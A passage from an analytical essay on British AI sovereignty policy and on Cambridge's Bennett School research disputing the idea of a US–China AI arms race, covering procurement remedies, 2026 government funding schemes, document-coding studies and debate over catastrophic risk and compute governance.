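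| Governance and regulation | Power to set limits and protect citizens | Advanced, but enforcement is still developing |
| Commercial ecosystem | Businesses that can obtain AI and profit from it | Growing, but short of money for expansion |

Britain had committed about £2 billion of public money to AI. The brief mentions £1 billion for public computing power and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies and negotiates with foreign ones. Microsoft alone announced £22 billion of investment in Britain in September 2025, around the time of a technology deal between the British and American governments. That is about eleven times the public commitment, so the state can't buy independence at every layer.

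ai@cam's main complaint, though, is that nearly all the public money goes into supply. The state pays for research and computers, and then its hospitals and departments buy finished products from large foreign companies. British start-ups get grants but few customers. The founders of one of them, Tract, closed it after two years and described the British market as "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". AI companies need customers for more than revenue, because their systems improve when people use them. A country can't develop a capability, put it in storage and expect it to work in a crisis.

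### How the four remedies would work

The brief's leading proposal is for the government to become an anchor customer, meaning a large and reliable early buyer. Departments would assess whether each AI purchase builds British capability or deepens dependence. A start-up that wins an NHS contract gets income, a real setting in which to test its product and a record to show investors, which lowers their risk. But the proposal depends on public institutions' capacity to adopt new technology, which the brief lists among Britain's most serious weaknesses. Public buyers who struggle to manage a large supplier such as Microsoft may do no better with a small start-up.

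The brief proposes using competition policy to stop dominant firms from locking customers into their own systems. The Competition and Markets Authority gained stronger powers over digital markets in 2024, as the 2019 Furman Review, on which Coyle sat, had recommended. If a department can move its data and workflows elsewhere, a smaller firm has a chance to win the next contract. Redbox is an awkward case for this remedy because it is hard to compete with a tool that comes with software the customer already owns, even if the supplier has broken no rule. The brief also proposes using intellectual property law so that foreign suppliers aren't the only ones to profit from NHS data and publicly funded research.

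The third remedy concerns Britain's non-binding agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. ai@cam wants them to require knowledge transfer and joint development as well as access. British engineers would help build systems and keep the skills if the partner left. This is the hardest of the four remedies to get, because a company with a leading model has little reason to train a future rival and can take its investment elsewhere. Britain would have to offer something scarce in return, such as the chance to prove a product in the NHS.

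Open-source development may be the most useful way to improve security. Once a department runs a downloaded model on British computers, the developer can't withdraw it, wherever the developer is based. ai@cam would connect open-source development to public computing power and to institutions that agree to use the results. Openness comes in degrees. The 2024 brief cites research that identified as many as fourteen ways in which a model can be open and found no model that was open in all of them. A department may be able to run a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

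### The case for buying the best model now

One objection to limiting dependence on foreign AI is that patients and taxpayers need good services now, and the best models are mostly foreign. A ministry that waits for a British equivalent loses savings every month. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, Tristan Shortland of the technology firm Infinity Group said that sovereignty "doesn't automatically create capability". Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting argued that even if Britain hosts its own data and runs smaller models at home, it remains dependent where it matters most if foreign companies still control the most capable models.

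The brief doesn't estimate what it would cost to favour British suppliers, and most of the cost would be hard to see. Suppose a department spends £10 million a year on staff time for a task. An American tool would halve that, and an equally priced British tool would cut it by 40%. Choosing the British tool would cost an extra £1 million a year in wages, where nobody reviewing the contract would look. That could be a fair price for two or three years while the British product catches up, but a permanent arrangement would subsidise a worse service.

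The strength of the objection depends on the reason for wanting sovereignty. Using a British supplier helps the economic case but does little by itself for the democratic one, since a secretive British company is no more accountable than a secretive American one. Transparency and a right to inspect the system would do more. For security, a department can buy the best foreign model and still insist on being able to switch suppliers, which protects it if one supplier fails or raises its prices. This doesn't help if the US government restricts every American supplier at once, so a few critical services need a fallback that runs in Britain, even if it is less capable.

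### What the government did in 2026

The government has moved some way towards the brief's position. After MPs warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, the government published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan. About two-thirds of the money, £750 million, is for a national supercomputer and domestic chips, so most of it again goes to supply. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, reported an open letter asking for far more from technology executives, some of whose companies would presumably receive part of the money.

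A smaller scheme comes much closer to making the state an anchor customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced its launch in August, with four competitions on NHS productivity, computing efficiency, defence and the security of AI agents. Small firms often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover or track record of larger ones, so the scheme can pay them upfront, and they keep the intellectual property they create. It began nine months after the brief, but ministers may not have taken the idea from Cambridge, since the brief says that many of these levers were already in government policy.

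By December the scheme had grown to £180 million, and the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced its first two contracts. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access, over 18 months, to leading open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) on British infrastructure, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of output. The first contract makes it easier to leave a supplier and the second provides a domestic fallback, so both reduce dependence without making officials use a worse model. Together they come to less than 3% of the scheme's budget. Both are for research and development, and neither commits a department to buy the finished product, which is the part of the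 anchor customer idea that start-ups need most.

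## Why does it reject the idea of an AI arms race?

British ministers who want to depend less on American AI have to decide whether countries are in an AI arms race. If they are, a country too small to win might do best to pick a side and stay close to it. AIxGEO, the project on AI and geopolitics that Harding directs, accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but rejects the idea of a race in which one country's gain is another's loss and somebody eventually wins. Its researchers argue that talk of a race makes governments behave worse and hides a good deal of cooperation elsewhere. They make the first point well, but their evidence of cooperation comes almost entirely from official documents and can't support everything they conclude from it.

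### Two studies of official documents

Turobov announced the research in April 2024 in *How geopolitical tensions are shaping the future of AI* (Turobov, 2024). He planned to map the common themes in the main international organisations' policy documents. He was already hoping for a "counter-narrative" to the arms race, and the project's page, Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*, still lists shifting the debate towards cooperation among its aims. Good research often starts from a hunch, but his early hope raises the question of whether the documents could have shown anything else.

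The first study, *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), came out that December. It covered 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the United Nations. Turobov and his co-authors found that the four bodies' approaches to AI complemented one another, and advised governments to cooperate now on farming, education, healthcare, the environment and cybersecurity instead of waiting for agreement on broad principles.

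A year later, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covered 327 documents, dated 2015 to 2024, from bodies with mainly non-Western members. These were the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union, the G20 group of major economies and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a voluntary forum of 21 economies. The paper extended the earlier thesis, arguing that most of the world is building a "third path" between Washington and Beijing by using AI on shared problems such as floods and pandemics, not by writing rules for each sector.

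An LLM did the first round of coding. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand, and drew a network linking each forum to every theme that its documents mentioned at least eight times. All four forums shared ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate. But eight mentions in 70 to 100 documents is a low threshold for calling a theme a priority, and some of the ten, such as "digital transformation" and "AI strategy and policy", are so broad that any organisation writing about AI would mention them that often.

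### Four ways to deal with bias

The second study's central idea is functional equivalence, the claim that different rules or institutions can achieve the same governance result. Its first worked example is algorithmic bias, where an AI system treats some groups unfairly, perhaps by refusing loans to women who would have repaid them.

| Forum | Documents | Approach to bias | Where the wording comes from |
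|---|---|---|---|
| APEC | 72 | Try systems and rules out first, in pilots and regulatory sandboxes (trials under a regulator's eye) | A 2023 publication on best practice |
| ASEAN | 85 | Have organisations that use AI put safeguards in place against discrimination | A guide to AI governance and ethics |
| African Union | 99 | Close the social gaps that AI could widen, such as those between men and women or town and country | A pledge to "work towards" doing so |
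| G20 | 71 | Train systems on varied data from many languages and cultures | A declaration by culture ministers |

Turobov and his co-authors conclude that the tools differ but "the safety outcome is the same", although they didn't measure any outcomes. Suppose lenders in Peru, Cambodia and Kenya all use the same AI to score loan applications. To show that the three countries' rules were equivalent, someone would have to compare how often the system wrongly turned down women in each country, before and after the rules took effect. The study only compares sentences, and it makes some of them sound firmer than they are. It describes ASEAN as mandating safeguards, but the guide uses the word "should", and the web summary, Bennett School of Public Policy's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), describes ASEAN's standards as voluntary.

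Transparency raises the same difficulty. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) argues that the forums' four approaches all produce decisions that the people affected can examine, contest and correct. ASEAN's approach is to tell people when AI is involved, but knowing that a computer refused your loan doesn't give you anyone to appeal to.

The idea doesn't work for data. APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely because their technology firms can use it. The African Union and ASEAN want more control at home, so that foreign companies don't train AI on their citizens' data and then sell them that AI. Turobov and colleagues concede that no single framework could combine the two positions, but still call them functionally equivalent because each suits its own members, which gives the phrase a different meaning. By this definition almost any two policies are equivalent, and a company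 that wants to move hospital scans from Nairobi to Tokyo still doesn't know whether it may. They make a better practical suggestion, which is to leave most data under national control and agree on sharing for particular purposes, such as weather records for climate research.

A modest version of functional equivalence is useful, because countries rarely copy each other's laws and regulators need a way to compare results. The study offers it as an alternative to the European Union's adequacy decisions, which approve other countries' data protection. According to the study, these decisions depend on whether a foreign law is identical to Europe's. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that foreign protection need only be "essentially equivalent", so Europe has been applying a form of the idea for years. The process is slow, with 16 adequacy decisions in seven years by the study's count.

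### Who is in the global majority?

According to the study's summary, this "global majority" accounts for 62% of the world's GDP and rejects the choice between America and China. The 62% is APEC's share alone, according to the introduction, and the G20's is 85%. Both forums include the United States and China, which together produce over two-fifths of world GDP. That is roughly two-thirds of APEC's share, so most of the GDP attributed to the "global majority" comes from the two rivals.

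Turobov expects the agreement between forums to last because they reached similar priorities independently, but the forums aren't very independent. Seven ASEAN members also belong to APEC, Indonesia is in the G20 as well, and the African Union joined the G20 in 2023. The G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD, and one of the ASEAN texts the study quotes on sandboxes is a joint statement with the United States. Shared members and borrowed wording could by themselves produce much of the agreement.

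*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports that the G20's 71 documents never describe AI governance in terms of a race or rivalry. This is also weak evidence, because G20 leaders' declarations need every member's agreement, so diplomats take out whatever would embarrass one of them. From 2022, the American government was restricting sales of advanced chips to China while signing these texts. Turobov himself notes that the documents barely touch on who owns AI and who profits from it, and he isn't sure that cooperation will turn into action under an American administration that has broken with earlier multilateral approaches. The study presents even the United States' boycott of the 2025 summit as a sign of the G20's value, since members kept working on technical questions, so it is hard to see what event would have counted against the thesis.

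A narrower but still useful argument holds up, which is that many governments have needs that the idea of an AI race leaves out. About 117 million people in South-East Asia work in very small businesses, many of them informal, which is more than formal companies employ. Rules that rely on a company's legal department will never reach them. According to ASEAN, 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly poorer ones, were missing from the major AI governance initiatives in 2024. These countries can work together on flood prediction or literacy now, without first agreeing on what AI is for.

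### The study's answers to its critics

Turobov and his co-authors answer four objections, including the charge that pluralism is a polite word for fragmentation. They reply that systems with different rules can still work together if someone translates between them. That is true, but most of the translating has yet to happen, and their own recommendations include setting up a formal way to do it.

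Their answer on enforcement is the best of the four. Critics say that none of these frameworks has penalties, and the reply is that training gets countries to comply instead, because you can't force a country to run complex safety checks if it has nobody to run them. Many governments are in that position. But training only helps officials who want to apply a rule, and it won't stop a government or company that understands the rule and would rather break it.

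In response to the concern that countries might weaken their rules to attract companies, the authors say the evidence shows the opposite, and quote the forums' commitments to responsible AI. But a government that planned to regulate companies lightly would make the same commitments. The authors also defend accepting less than the EU's rules, which carry penalties. They argue that few countries will copy European law, and that countries follow rules they helped to write. This is plausible, but they give no compliance figures for either kind of rule.

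### Essays against the metaphor

In June 2026 the project challenged the metaphor directly in an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include a historian of war, a former foreign minister and John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which funded the second study. They share a worry that describing AI development as a race could turn it into one.

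Harding thinks competition between countries is inevitable, but she objects to leaders who believe it has a finish line. Since nobody knows where that line is, she writes in a passage reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She would rather they thought of the Space Race, in which rivals ended up agreeing on rules. The American government draws the opposite lesson from that history. Its AI Action Plan calls for the United States and its allies to win the AI race as America won the Space Race, a line that Lawfare quotes and criticises.

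The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 supports Harding's point that rivals can accept limits while they are still competing, since it banned nuclear weapons in orbit two years before the Moon landing. But people at the time also called the space contest a race, and the name didn't prevent the treaty, which weakens her case.

Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, argues in his essay in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that domestic pressure can matter as much as real danger in locking states into arms races. There has been plenty of that pressure over AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, urging him to win the "AI War". Companies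 like Wang's stood to gain from the belief that there was a race. Still, a country locked into a race for bad reasons can't get out just by describing it differently.

Kono Taro, the former Japanese foreign minister, takes a different view from the rest. He draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about technological change. A minister who took this warning seriously might well decide to move faster on AI. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) describes allies like Japan as a key American advantage because they have advanced AI of their own and control parts of the supply chain. On that view, the rivalry between the US and China is one source of Japan's influence.

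Coyle makes the economic case in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and can raise growth wherever people use it. She suspects that people confuse competition between countries with the fight for market share between leading American and Chinese companies, which is close to zero-sum. She thinks the arms race metaphor is harmful for middle powers (OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China) because it turns economic security into a question of whose side to join.

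Her alternative starts from the fact that about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and no country can build its digital infrastructure without foreign ones. A government should therefore find out which supply links it could lose and prepare for losing them, with much the same remedies that ai@cam proposed for Britain. Her example of a country that has chosen carefully is Vietnam, which backs a domestic company, FPT, and research on Vietnamese-language models, while keeping important foreign partnerships. In July, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) added that middle powers should pool complementary strengths in small groups, since they cannot achieve full independence.

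Coyle also makes a claim that her opponents could use. She accuses the United States of using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who don't comply. If she is right, a lead in AI could bring power over other countries as well as higher incomes, and such power is much closer to zero-sum than income is.

### The case that the race is real

People who believe there is an AI arms race base their argument on power. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that technology races are about politics. In its view, the United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means of gaining the power to shape one. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what determines military strength, and thinks much depends on whether America and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries. The historian Niall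 Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them. Writing in June, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

Countries can be in a military AI race even if AI's economic benefits aren't zero-sum. Britain and Vietnam can both get richer from AI while the American and Chinese navies each try to find the other's submarines first. In that contest only the gap between the two sides matters, and cooperation on flood prediction doesn't change that gap. Turobov and colleagues picked their five fields partly because they raise fewer security concerns, so we could learn little about weapons from success in those fields.

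Turobov partly answers this by noting that NATO set up a board to put ethical principles for AI into practice, even though its then secretary general had spoken of "fierce competition" in 2019. But this shows only that allies can agree on rules among themselves, which was not in dispute. His argument about terrorists and criminals is stronger. Capable AI increasingly runs on ordinary hardware, so small groups may soon be able to mount attacks that only states could once carry out. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear such attacks, and rivals have cooperated against a common danger before without trusting each other.

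How much the race matters depends largely on how long a lead lasts. If competitors can copy each new model within months, being ahead brings little advantage, and Coyle's comparison with electricity holds up well. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it, and the race would have a finish line of sorts. Harding denies that any such line exists, but her best argument is that even if it did, nationalism and isolation wouldn't make AI safer. Countries become more tempted to skip safety tests as the line seems to get closer, and reaching it first gains them nothing if they can't control the system they've built.

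### Catastrophic risk

The School's leaders have written far more about growth and dependence than about AI that escapes human control or helps someone to kill on a huge scale. In her essay, Coyle dismisses "superintelligence next year", meaning AI far more capable than people, as fanciful industry hype. She gives no argument for this, and her claim is only about timing. Someone could doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 and still want governments to be ready for it by 2030. Harding treats safety mainly as a reason for countries to work together. Kenny wrote neither of the studies and has no essay in the anthology.

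The studies don't fill this gap. The School's press release, *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025), refers to shared "AI safety outcomes", but the examples are mostly about fairness and accountability. "AI risks" was one of the coded themes, but only the African Union and the G20 mentioned it eight times or more, so it isn't among the ten shared priorities.

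Coyle had earlier co-written a much more direct proposal, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), with 18 others, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers then at OpenAI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count and withhold than data or software, and very few companies can make them. Governments could therefore use chips to see who is training large models, direct computing power towards beneficial projects, or stop dangerous ones. *Computing Power* also warns that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms would weaken them.

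The paper appeared in February 2024, before AIxGEO's studies, and the project took a different approach. Hardware is an awkward tool for calming a rivalry. In figures that Turobov cited that April, American firms contributed 39% of the value of the world's chip supply chain, six American allies and partners about 53%, and China 6%. An inspector could use that concentration to check that countries were keeping to a treaty, but Washington can also use it to hold China back. Counting large chip orders also comes too late to control a dangerous model that already runs on an ordinary computer.

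Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, gave the Bennett School of Public Policy's annual lecture on 26 November 2026, "We're all going to die! (Or are we?)", which Coyle chaired. According to the School's description of the event, she suspects that both the people who predict extinction and those who expect AI to solve everything underestimate how complicated the next 50 years will be. She is an optimist, though not because she trusts technology to improve things unaided. These are her views, not the School's. In her essay for the anthology, she compared AI with aviation, where decades of testing, regulation and learning from mistakes have made flying remarkably safe. The comparison suits AI failures that are small enough for an industry to learn from, as it does from a plane crash, but is less reassuring about a failure too large to learn from afterwards.
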